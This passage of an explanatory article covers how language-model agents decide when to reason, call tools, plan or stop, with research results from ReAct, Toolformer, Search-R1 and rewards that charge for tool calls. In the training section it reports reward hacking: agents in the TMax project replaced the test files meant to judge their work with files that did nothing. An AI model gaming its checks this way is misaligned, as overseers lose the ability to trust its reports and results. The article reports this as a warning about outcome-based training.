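# Control Models for Reasoning and Tool Use in Language-Model Agents

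## What a control component in a language-model agent decides

A language-model agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as answering a research question, repairing a program or booking a journey. The model itself only takes in text and generates text that plausibly follows. The ordinary software around it, called the runtime, assembles the model's input, executes the actions named in its output, and enforces limits. At each step, the agent can reason further, consult an outside source, act, stop, or ask a person for help. The control component is the part of the agent that decides which of these to do.

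Some control components are a few lines of code in the runtime, such as a rule that ends every task after ten steps. Others are separate, often small models called controllers, which regulate the model that solves the problem (the reasoner). In other agents, control is a skill that developers have trained into the main model, with no separate component. "Control model" is a loose label for the learned kinds. It is unrelated to "AI control", a research programme on getting safe work out of models that their developers do not trust.

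### Thought, action and observation

Today's agents grew out of two findings from 2022, the first of which concerned reasoning alone. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put a few worked examples into the model's input, each with its intermediate steps written out. The model then wrote out its own steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model said 27 when the examples gave only final answers, but got the correct answer, 9, when they included the steps.

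The benefit varied with the problem. The largest models' scores more than doubled on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, but barely changed or fell on the easiest one-step problems. Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or write the reasoning after the answer. Neither did much better than answering directly, so the benefit came from writing out the steps before the answer.

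A chain of thought draws only on information the model already has, and an early factual error carries into the steps that follow. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets the model alternate between reasoning and looking things up. Its question-answering agent has three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string within the page, and finish with an answer. The model writes a thought ("I need to find when this magazine started"), then an action. The runtime carries out the action and appends the result, called the observation, to the text. The model then uses the extended text to write its next thought. The whole sequence, from the question to the final answer, is called a trajectory.

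Yao and colleagues formalized this by expanding the set of options available to the agent. Let *A* be the set of actions that affect the environment and *L* the space of all possible language. A ReAct agent chooses from *A* ∪ *L*, whereas an ordinary agent chooses only from *A*. A thought is a choice from *L*. It doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, but it is added to the context *c*, on which the next choice depends. The agent can therefore choose whether to think before it acts. In the question-answering tasks, however, the format of the examples imposed a thought before each action. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores that can take more than 50 moves, they let the model decide when to think.

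ReAct's results were mixed. With the PaLM-540B model, it scored 60.9% on the fact-checking set Fever, against 56.3% for chain of thought alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, it scored slightly lower than chain of thought, 27.4% against 29.4%. In ALFWorld, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In a sample of failed HotpotQA trajectories that Yao and colleagues read, reasoning errors accounted for 47% of the ReAct failures, including frequent loops in which the model repeated its previous thought and action. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. After a loop or a failed search, the agent needed to try something different, but nothing reliably made it do so.

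*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the gains. In its experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld, performance depended on close similarity between the worked examples and the task, and even small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, reduced it. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but less so to the loop itself, which later developers trained into models instead of teaching by example. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert describes interleaved reasoning and action as the pattern that every modern agent still uses. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* also describes models that the company trained to use tools within their chain of thought.

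### One tool call from start to finish

Current agents act through tool calls, structured text in which the model names an external function and its arguments for the runtime to execute. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the model decides when and how to call them but never runs anything itself.

Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* gives the example of a tool named `read_temperature`. The developer writes a description that states in plain words that the tool returns a room's temperature in degrees Celsius, and declares one required argument, `location`, which must be text. The runtime places this description, which is the model's only information about the tool, in the model's input along with the user's request for the current temperature.

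The model then generates a tool call instead of an answer. The call contains the tool's name, the argument `location: "living room"` and an identifier. The runtime detects the call, looks up the function, runs it and gets back "25". It adds this result to the conversation under the same identifier, so that the model can match the result to the request, and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model now answers in ordinary text that the temperature is 25°C. The loop ends because this output contains no tool call.

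The user in this example never named a room. In some runs the model filled in "living room", and in others it asked which room the user meant. The same model with the same tool made two different control decisions, and no code in the runtime made either more likely.

Whether a faulty call runs also depends on the runtime's check. When Educated Guesswork added a second tool to turn on the heating, the model called it with no arguments, although the description required a room. The demonstration program ran the call anyway. Production systems are stricter. OpenAI, for example, offers a mode that makes the generated arguments conform to the declared format. Such a check would have caught the missing room but not the invented "living room", which has the right form.

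The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard that Anthropic originally developed, gives tool providers and agents a common format for listing tools, calling them and returning results. Many different agents can therefore use the same interface to a database or calendar. The runtime translates between this format and the model's own, so the model needs no knowledge of the protocol.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires the server that provides a tool to validate all inputs and control access. If a date is in the wrong format, for example, the server reports the error in the tool's result, and the runtime should pass the error to the model so that it can correct the call. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

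### Five choices and their price

Thinking more lengthens the chain of thought and uses only computation and time. Calling a tool for information uses both, may incur a fee, and discloses the query to whoever runs the tool. Acting is also done through a tool call, but it changes something outside the agent, for example by turning on the heating, sending an email or deleting a file. Stopping commits the agent to the result it has so far. Asking for help takes a person's attention, and people who receive too many questions stop reading them carefully. A tool can also prompt the request for help. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server may respond to a call by requesting further input, and Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm with the user before a query deletes data.

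One objective covers all five choices. The control component should maximise

expected task reward − cost of computation − penalty for risk.

The reward is what a correct answer or a finished job is worth. The penalty stands for the harm that a step might do, or for the danger of taking it where nobody can check. For a single further step of thinking or information-gathering, the relevant quantity is the value of computation: the expected gain from the step minus its cost. Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right if it answers now, *p′* its average chance after the step, *V* the value of a right answer and *c* the cost. Then

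value of computation = *V*(*p′* − *p*) − *c*,

and, risk aside, the step is worth taking when the result is positive.

Suppose a right answer adds 1 to an agent's score and a search subtracts 0.10. If the search would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.60 to 0.90, it raises the expected score by 0.20. If the chance is already 0.85, a search that raises it to 0.90 lowers the expected score by 0.05. The break-even starting chance for a search that raises it to 0.90 is 0.80. If the query in the first case would also disclose a client's name to an outside company, and the developer sets the penalty for that at 0.25, the net value of the search falls from 0.20 to −0.05.

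The agent has at best an estimate of *p*, and the estimate is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.85 are right about 85% of the time. An agent that estimates 0.85 when the true figure is 0.60 will skip the search and forgo the gain of 0.20. Looking only one step ahead can also mislead the agent. Suppose a question needs two searches, each with a penalty of 0.1, and the first leaves the chance of a correct answer at 0.60 while the second raises it to 0.95. The first search appears to lose 0.1 on its own, so a component that evaluates each search separately would never run it, even though the two together raise the chance by 0.35 for a total penalty of 0.2.

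Developers often use simple rules instead. Yao and colleagues tried two. Under the first, the model answered a question many times from memory, and the agent searched Wikipedia only if the most common answer appeared in fewer than half of the attempts. Disagreement among the attempts served as a crude measure of *p*. This rule scored 64.6% on Fever, against 60.4% for voting alone and 60.9% for ReAct alone. On HotpotQA it scored 34.2%, barely above the 33.4% for voting. Under the second rule, the agent searched first and fell back on voting if it had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever. This rule did best on HotpotQA, at 35.1%. The limits had some basis in evidence, since fewer than 1% of the correct HotpotQA trajectories had run to seven steps. Both rules captured part of the benefit of good control, but which one was better depended on the task.

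### A level that works and a level that steers

The idea that one process supervises another comes from psychology, where cognitive control means the ability to direct one's own attention, memory and thinking towards a goal. In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published an influential framework for how people manage their own learning, which separates an object level that does the work from a meta level that holds a simplified model of it. The meta level receives information from the object level (monitoring) and sends back instructions (control). For example, a student memorising foreign vocabulary uses her sense of how well she knows each word to decide which words to study again and when to stop.

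An agent with a separate controller fits this scheme fairly well. The reasoner solves the problem at the object level, and the controller reads its output and has it continue, check or stop. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, argue that designers should borrow from psychology deliberately, because there are too many possible agent designs to search by trial and error. One of their examples is the Modular Agentic Planner, which includes modules that propose actions, monitor for errors and predict the results of actions. It was inspired by the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning, and did well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. This shows that the template can work, but the reason may be the extra checking rather than the resemblance to a brain.

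The analogy fails in several ways. A student's sense of knowing a word arises from her own memory, whereas a controller that reads a chain of thought has only the text, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares agents with brains, adds that in a brain the circuits that choose actions have continuous access to signals about confidence and error. In most agents, the runtime must first put any such signal into words or data fields. A limit of seven steps steers the agent but monitors only a counter. Where control is a trained skill, the same network writes both the calculation and the remark that the calculation needs checking, so the two levels describe two functions rather than two parts. The analogy does not require an agent to be aware of its own thinking.

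### Where control sits

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* compares agent designs by where control is located. The "cut" is the boundary between the learned model and the engineered software around it, named by analogy with Descartes's division of mind from body. People or the runtime can handle permissions, memory, retries and stopping rules, or the model can learn to handle them itself. The paper describes three regions along this range from external to learned control.

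At one end, the system plans, forecasts or checks, and a person decides what to do with the result. This limits what the system can do on its own, which the paper describes as attractive for safety. But a person who relies too readily on the advice has only nominal control, and badly calibrated advice can do harm at scale without the system taking any action.

In the middle of the range, the model proposes actions and the runtime decides whether and how to carry them out. Most current agents work this way. Developers can log every call, restrict the available tools and run code in a sealed environment, all without retraining the model. The drawback is that the model and the runtime can exchange control information only as text, and performance can depend heavily on how the runtime formats it. Lambert reports a case from NVIDIA in which one model initially scored 3.8% on SWE-bench Verified,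 a set of software repair tasks, inside OpenAI's Codex software and 34.6% inside a different runtime, Qwen Code. A model's score therefore means little unless the runtime is reported with it.

At the other end, the model itself learns when to seek information, backtrack, stop or hand over. According to the paper, such agents are likely to cope better with long tasks and unexpected disturbances, but to be harder to audit because fewer important decisions are explicit settings that an outsider can inspect or change.

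The paper supports these trade-offs by argument and reports no experiments of its own. By its account, evidence that agents with an external runtime had become insensitive to the runtime's details would weaken the case for moving control into the model, and evidence that auditing methods were keeping pace with autonomy would weaken the case against it. A single agent can also divide the choices between the model and outside controls. The thermometer program left stopping entirely to the model, since its loop had no step limit. Yao and colleagues let the model choose its searches but capped their number. A company might do the same and also require a person to approve payments.

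### How training puts control into the model

Developers mainly use two methods to teach a model such decisions. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect trajectories that show good behaviour, including the thoughts and tool calls, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make it more likely to produce the same text in the same situation. They normally leave the tools' results out of this adjustment because, as Lambert explains, the model should learn to use a search engine, not imitate one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own trajectories, a program or a person scores them, and the adjustment makes the choices in high-scoring trajectories more likely. This method needs only a way to score results, not demonstrations, but a single score at the end of a trajectory gives little information about which of its many steps contributed to the result.

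Early results already favoured training over prompting. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories. This moved ReAct from the worst of the four methods they compared at those sizes to the best, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. Toolformer, from 2023, went further by having a model generate its own examples of tool use.

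Reinforcement learning has since moved more of the control into the model. Lambert cites Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026. As its developers used more computation for this training, its scores and the average number of steps it took rose across eight kinds of task, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to work longer. The NVIDIA case shows a similar effect. Training inside the Codex software raised the model's score there from 3.8% to 26.4%, while the same training inside Qwen Code, which the model already handled well, added 0.6 points.

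*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* expects this drift to continue unless developers resist it. It also warns that a model trained hard on outcomes may learn to exploit gaps in the scoring or in the runtime's checks. Lambert describes an example from TMax, an open project for training agents that work at the command line. Some of its agents replaced the test files meant to judge their work with files that did nothing.

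## Toolformer and Search-R1: how models learn to issue API calls

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, and most tool calls are requests to an API. Ordinary text contains few such calls, so a model that has only learned to continue text has little basis for deciding when to make one or what to put in it. Toolformer addressed this by inserting useful calls into existing text and training a model to imitate the result. Two years later, Search-R1 let models practise with a working search engine and rewarded correct answers.

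### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, produce its own examples of tool use, so people needed to write only a handful for each tool. The five tools were a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator, a calendar that returned the current date, and a system that translated phrases into English.

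Toolformer started from a large collection of web text. For each tool, it prompted GPT-J with a few worked examples to add calls to a passage. It computed the probability that the model would begin a call at each position and kept the most probable positions. It then sampled several candidate calls at each, executed them all, and discarded every call whose result did not make the following text easier to predict. Finally, it fine-tuned GPT-J on the original passages with the remaining calls and their results inserted.

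The filter relies on the model's loss. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a candidate call at position *i* in a passage *x*, let *L*(*z*) be the loss on the rest of the passage when the model also sees some extra text *z*:

*L*(*z*) = −Σ *w*ⱼ₋ᵢ log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁), summed from *j* = *i* to the end of the passage.

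The weights *w* shrink over the first five tokens and are zero after that, so a call has to help with the words right beside it. Schick and colleagues computed the loss with no call, with the call but no result, and with both the call and its result. They kept the call if

min(*L* with no call, *L* with the call only) − *L* with the call and result ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that they chose for each tool.

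Suppose the loss is 2.1 with no call, 2.2 with a call but no result, and 0.9 with the result, and the threshold is 1.0. The smaller of the first two losses is 2.1, so the gain is 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2 and the filter keeps the call. With natural logarithms, a gain of 1.2 means the result makes the next few tokens about 3.3 times as probable on average. If the call without its result had already lowered the loss to 1.5, the gain would be only 0.6 and the filter would discard the call, because the wording of the query would have accounted for much of the improvement.

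One passage in the data gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. A call to the question-answering system returned that number, for a gain of 2.08. Another passage reported that 85 patients, or 23%, had reached hospital alive. The model proposed dividing 85 by 23, which is meaningless, and the gain was −0.02. But the filter makes mistakes. For a page with the headline "Catch this fast train to success!", a Wikipedia search returned an article about a pop song, and the gain was still 0.92.

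At inference, the runtime executes a call as soon as the fine-tuned model writes the arrow that followed each call in the training examples.

On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, against 7.5% for plain GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. Some of this gain came from the training itself, since Toolformer still scored 14.8% with its tools disabled. It also beat GPT-3 at filling in missing facts in statements from the SQuAD data, 33.8% to 26.8%. On Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into Google, it improved on GPT-J (17.7% against 12.8%) but fell short of GPT-3 (22.6%). For these questions, it relied on a simple Wikipedia search that often returned poor matches. Most of the tools gave no benefit to models with fewer than about 775 million parameters.

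These scores are weaker evidence of the model's judgement than they seem, because the runtime started a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely tokens, even if it was not the most likely. The runtime allowed at most one call per question. This setting left the model almost no choice about whether to call a tool. Toolformer called one on 98.1% of the questions from T-REx, another set of missing facts, and scored 53.5%. When the runtime started a call only if the marker was the most likely token, the model called a tool on 40.3% of the questions and scored 47.8%. It was right on 44.3% of the questions it then answered unaided, compared with 34.9% of all questions when it had no tools, so it was somewhat selective and mostly skipped calls on easier questions.

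Toolformer has other limits. It sampled each call independently, so its training data contained no examples of one tool's output becoming another's input. The model also could not rephrase a failed search or browse through results, and small changes in wording affected whether it made a call. For some tools, few documents produced useful calls; more than a million yielded only a few thousand for the calculator. When estimating the value of computation, the filter measured how much a call improved the model's prediction of the next few words but ignored the resources the call used.

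### Search-R1: learning from the final answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to remove the restriction to single, independent calls. It trained models to alternate between reasoning and searching, as a ReAct agent does, without example trajectories. A short instruction tells the model to place its reasoning, search queries and final answer between different pairs of markers. When the model closes a query, the runtime retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts them between another pair of markers. The cycle ends when the model gives an answer or reaches the limit of four actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the runtime inserts a sentence in the model's voice that calls the action incorrect and proposes to think again.

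One test question asked for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained by reinforcement learning without search named the wrong singer, Beyoncé, and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model searched for the fragrance and found Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. The second query depended on the result of the first, and Toolformer could not learn this kind of chain.

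The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues gave no credit for a good query or for correct use of the markers, and they charged nothing for a search. Training adjusts the model to maximise

average reward − *β* × (distance from the original model),

where the distance, a standard measure called KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. The researchers set *β* to 0.001, so the second term restrains the model only lightly.

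As is usual in training for tool use, the adjustment leaves out the retrieved text. Otherwise, a correct answer would train the model to generate the Wikipedia passages itself, and a wrong answer would train it to avoid text it had not generated. Search-R1 multiplies each token's contribution to the training loss by 1 if the model generated it and by 0 if the search engine returned it. The passages still influence the model's next step. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 across seven test sets with this mask and 0.343 without it.

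The models came from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Jin and colleagues trained them on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested them on those two datasets and five others not used in training. The scores below are the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over all seven datasets. "Base" models have only learned to continue text, and "instruct" models have been trained further to follow instructions.

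| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval before answering | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Prompting the model to search while reasoning (Search-o1) | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.310 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1, base | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1, instruct | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

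Jin and colleagues report average relative gains over retrieval baselines of 41% for the 7B model and 20% for the 3B model. The comparison with reinforcement learning without search is more informative because both models had the same kind of training and only one had the tool. At 14B, Search-R1 beat the model trained without search, its strongest competitor, by about a third. Results for the smallest model were uneven. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, the 3B base model scored 0.088 after training, while prompting alone reached 0.320.

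Retrieving three passages per search gave a better average score (0.431) than retrieving one (0.375) or five (0.400). Jin and colleagues suggest that a single passage often misses the answer, while five include irrelevant material that may teach the model to rely less on search results. All these results come from questions with short factual answers, using a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Such answers are much easier to score than an open-ended report drawn from the live web.

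### Tool calls made within reasoning

OpenAI applied the same general pattern to its commercial models o3 and o4-mini, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. OpenAI (2025) reports in the models' system card that they use tools in their chains of thought, including web search, Python, and operations that crop or transform images. According to OpenAI's function calling guide, this built-in tool use makes the models better at reasoning about when and how to make a call.

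As in a ReAct agent, the model can alternate between reasoning and tool calls several times before answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* describes a demonstration with a photograph of illegible handwriting. The model zoomed in, recognised that the writing was upside down, rotated the image and transcribed the text. With a program that ran a fixed sequence of image operations, the developer would have had to foresee the upside-down page.

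Willison writes in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* that tool use was not new in these models, but that using tools within the chain of thought appeared to bring very significant improvements. The models differed from their predecessors in other ways, so tool use may explain only part of the improvement.

Later systems use the same pattern for specialised work. *ToolSciVer* (2026) describes a model that checks scientific claims against figures and tables. In one case, a model reasoning without tools identified the important bars in a chart but could not read their labels and values. The ToolSciVer model called a tool that extracted the chart's contents as structured data, which gave it the country-level figures it needed.

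Reinforcement learning can make such calls more or less frequent. Search-R1 models searched more often as training went on. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also raised tool use on mathematical problems above the level that supervised fine-tuning had produced. But in *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), which trained a model to use image tools, calls fell from about 0.63 per example to between 0.10 and 0.12 within roughly 300 training steps. *OpenThinkIMG* attributes the drop to the model learning to reserve tools for cases where they clearly helped. Calls would also fall if a model stopped using tools it needed, so the number of calls cannot establish whether training has improved the model's decisions about when to use tools.

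### When a call adds nothing

After finding McComb, Mississippi, the Search-R1 model in the fragrance example ran a third search, for the location of McComb, and then wrote that it already knew the state from the previous search. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the model verifying its answer. But the earlier result had stated both the city and the state, so the third search used extra computation without adding information. Nothing in the reward discouraged it, and the instruction allowed any number of searches.

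Whether a call is necessary depends on the model as well as the question. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore treats a call as necessary when the particular model can't consistently answer the query correctly without help. A small model may need to look up a fact that a larger one can recall reliably. Earlier work mostly had people or a strong model label each query, and concentrated on obvious cases such as today's weather.

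*ToolGate* (2026) measured the immediate effect of tool calls by a ReAct agent that answered multiple-choice questions about images. The agent had to commit to an answer just before and just after each call. Only 11.8% of the calls changed a wrong answer to a right one, while 9.9% changed a right answer to a wrong one. The other 78.3% did not change whether the answer was correct. These figures probably overstate how many calls were wasted, because a call can prepare for a later one without changing the current answer, as the first search for the fragrance did. But the calls spoiled almost as many answers as they corrected, so an extra call made as a precaution can do harm.

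### A reward that charges for calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, changed the reward so that it favours correct answers with few calls. Their reward for a trajectory is

*α* × *r*(tool) × *r*(answer),

where *r*(answer) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is a scaling constant that they set to 1. The tool factor compares *m*, the number of calls in the trajectory, with *n*, an estimate of the fewest calls that the question requires. They take *n* from the model's own correct attempts at the same question. The published formula simplifies to

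*r*(tool) = sin(π*m* / (*m* + *n*)) if *n* is 1 or more,

*r*(tool) = cos(π*m* / (2*m* + *B*)) if *n* is 0,

where *B* is the maximum number of calls allowed.

If the best known solution uses one search, a correct answer gets a factor of 1 with one search, 0.87 with two, 0.71 with three and 0.59 with four. If the model has already answered the question correctly without searching, and the limit is four searches, a correct answer with one search gets 0.87. These values are for group-relative training (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. For PPO, another common reinforcement learning method, which needs no such group, the factor simply falls as the number of calls rises.

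Multiplying the two parts gives the model no reward for a wrong answer, even if it made few calls. When Wang and colleagues added the parts instead, the model collected reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

Under a multiplicative reward, a model may still have to choose between making fewer searches and answering more questions correctly. Suppose that one search leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and three searches 80% of the time. At the rates above, the average reward is 0.60 for one search and 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57 for three. The reward favours the single search, even though it produces 20 fewer correct answers per hundred questions. Wang and colleagues argue that their reward preserves accuracy, but their proof assumes an ideal model that answers every question correctly.

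They tested the reward for fewer calls by adding it to their own reproduction of Search-R1. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers and the average number of searches per question, first without and then with the reward.

| Model and training method | Test set | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | Natural Questions | 0.403 → 0.355 | 1.74 → 1.01 |
| 3B, PPO | HotpotQA | 0.279 → 0.260 | 1.72 → 1.03 |
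| 3B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 0.404 → 0.444 | 1.43 → 1.01 |
| 3B, GRPO | HotpotQA | 0.312 → 0.365 | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | Natural Questions | 0.449 → 0.446 | 3.28 → 1.04 |
| 7B, PPO | HotpotQA | 0.380 → 0.383 | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 0.399 → 0.444 | 1.70 → 0.99 |
| 7B, GRPO | HotpotQA | 0.341 → 0.366 | 2.11 → 1.01 |

The 7B model had the largest reduction, 68.3%, and lost almost no accuracy. The 3B model trained with PPO lost nearly five percentage points on Natural Questions. All the GRPO models became more accurate, but this may be partly due to steadier training, since Wang and colleagues also found that their reward delayed the collapse that GRPO is prone to. Without the reward, the 7B model trained with PPO searched about twice as often as the 3B one, although a larger model should be able to recall more facts. Wang and colleagues call this cognitive offloading,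 a term from psychology for relying on outside aids instead of one's own thinking.

The comparison may overstate the reward's benefit for two reasons. Their reproduction of the 7B model with PPO and the version with the new reward both scored below the 0.480 and 0.433 that Jin and colleagues had reported on the same test sets. They also changed the instruction to tell the model to make every search count, which may account for some of the reduction in calls. But the wording can't explain all of it, because calls also fell by 41% to 67% in their experiments with mathematics and a code tool, where they kept the original instruction. In those experiments, accuracy stayed the same in one of four comparisons and fell by 3.3 or 3.4 points in the other three, about one problem in a test of 30.

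Wang and colleagues measure efficiency by tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the total number of calls. For the 7B model with PPO on Natural Questions, it rose from 0.136 to 0.429. But it also rose by 51% for the 3B model that had become less accurate, so the measure is useful only when reported beside accuracy.

*CARE-PO* (2026) criticises the estimate of *n* because it shifts as the model changes during training. For example, if the model once guesses correctly without searching, *n* drops to 0, and a correct answer that it properly looked up then earns less than full reward. *CARE-PO* also notes that a reward for efficiency can give every attempt in a group the same score. Group-relative training relies on differences between attempts, so such a group provides no training signal.

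### Whether restraint costs accuracy

Direct comparisons from 2026 have produced conflicting results. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing reward that accounts for problem difficulty, reports that the method of Wang and colleagues consistently reduced accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. Its own method improved accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest by 6.6 points while making 44.4% fewer calls. The comparison used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and allowed one call per problem. *AdaTIR* also had to evaluate Wang and colleagues' method independently because the original code was not public. The result is good evidence that rewarding fewer calls can reduce a small model's accuracy, but weaker evidence about which of the two rewards is better.

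*ToolSciVer* found the opposite effect with a reward term like the one Wang and colleagues had introduced. The term raised accuracy by 4.24 points on one test of scientific claims and by 5.14 on another. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, and the average response became about half as long. The model had been instructed to use tools in this experiment, so there were redundant calls to remove. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) offers a reason why fewer calls can help. It compared models with and without tools and found that access to tools lowered some scores. On mathematical tasks, calls sometimes shortened the reasoning without improving the answer.

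Penalising every call equally is a crude way to remove bad calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that uniform penalties and hard limits may also suppress exploration where tools would have helped. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) lists too few calls among the common faults of tool-using models, along with too many calls and excessive thinking after a result arrives.

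A more selective reward credits the calls that supply necessary evidence. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) applied this to models that reason about images. In a judged sample, 78.8% of its 8B model's calls were necessary and contributed to the answer, compared with 69.0% for another 8B model. The share of trajectories in which every call was necessary and the final answer was correct rose from 39.0% to 58.7%. The part of the reward that discouraged repeated requests for the same evidence cut them from 13.5% of calls to 1.0%. Choosing the wrong tool remained the most common fault, which a reward for fewer calls would do little to correct.

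Developers can also reduce calls without retraining the model. *AT-AT* (2026) used records of past agent runs to rewrite tool descriptions. In tests with three sets of production tools, total calls fell from 176 to 133, from 121 to 86 and from 114 to 76. Another language model rated the answers lower in the first two tests and higher in the third. The tests were small, and in the second the agent completed none of the held-out tasks with either version of the descriptions. Still, they show that changing the text a model is given can affect its calls about as much as some changes in training.

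*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates necessary from unnecessary tool calls. Its 18 environments include calculations of different sizes, facts the model may not know, and operations it may not carry out reliably. Instructions that discouraged unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones, and requiring the model to reason about whether it needed a tool lowered accuracy too much on hard tasks. The paper's own method, Probe&Prefill, combines a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, with prefilling, which supplies the first words of the model's response. It reduced calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. The best alternative either removed only 4.2% of calls at similar accuracy or lost about five times as much accuracy for a similar reduction. On a more realistic search benchmark,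 Probe&Prefill removed up to 56% of calls with no loss of accuracy.

If a probe can detect the need for a tool before the model acts, then the weakness lies partly in how the model turns that information into a decision. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* similarly traced most failures to the step between recognizing whether a tool was needed and acting. Training a model to estimate its own knowledge more accurately would leave many of these failures in place, unless the training also changed how the model acts on the estimate.

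## Learning When to Plan: an agent trained to choose when to deliberate

An agent can think too little or too much, just as it can make too few or too many tool calls. ReAct's question-answering format required a thought before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to decide at each step of a long game whether to write a new plan or keep following the old one. A plan in their system is a short text about what to do next, often over several steps. The runtime keeps it in the model's input until the model replaces it.

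### Why planning at every step can hurt

Planning at every step uses tokens and can also make the agent perform worse. Each plan is an imperfect guess, and a new guess at every step can send the agent back before the last plan has had time to work. To measure this, Paglieri and colleagues built Partially Observable Graph Search (POGS), in which an agent moves through a network of numbered points towards a target and sees only the connections near it. They counted how often the agent returned to the point it had occupied two steps earlier. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, backtracked most when prompted to plan at every step, and it reached the target less often than when it planned at longer intervals. It also backtracked a lot when it never planned. Having a plan seems to have reduced backtracking, but constantly replacing the plan undid the benefit.

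The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses among 17 actions to gather materials, make tools, find food and fight off creatures. Its score depends on how many of 22 achievements it unlocks. Over 100 games, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Its average output was 560 tokens without plans, 11,511 with a plan every four steps and 38,836 with a plan at every step. In this test, planning at every step was no worse than never planning, but it lost most of the benefit of planning every four steps and used more than three times as many tokens.

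The best interval varied with the model and the game. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in Crafter as it planned more often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also did badly there when it planned at every step, though partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning. In POGS, Gemini did best with no plan or a single plan at the start. Paglieri and colleagues suggest the task was too easy for it to need more planning.

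A fixed schedule tuned to one model may therefore work badly for another. Paglieri and colleagues told the model to plan only when necessary, but it tended to plan either always or never. They concluded that the model needed training to learn when to plan.

### The benefit and cost of a new plan

Paglieri and colleagues apply the value of computation to plans. Let *c* be everything in the agent's input and *V* the reward it can expect from that point on. The benefit of planning is the average, over the new plans the model might write, of

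*V*(*c*, new plan) − *V*(*c*, old plan).

The cost is

*C*(tokens) + *C*(latency) + *C*(noise).

The token cost is proportional to the length of the plan. Latency is the time that planning takes, which would matter for a robot but is effectively zero in games that wait for the agent's move. The noise term stands for the instability that comes from changing plans too often:

*C*(noise) = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*),

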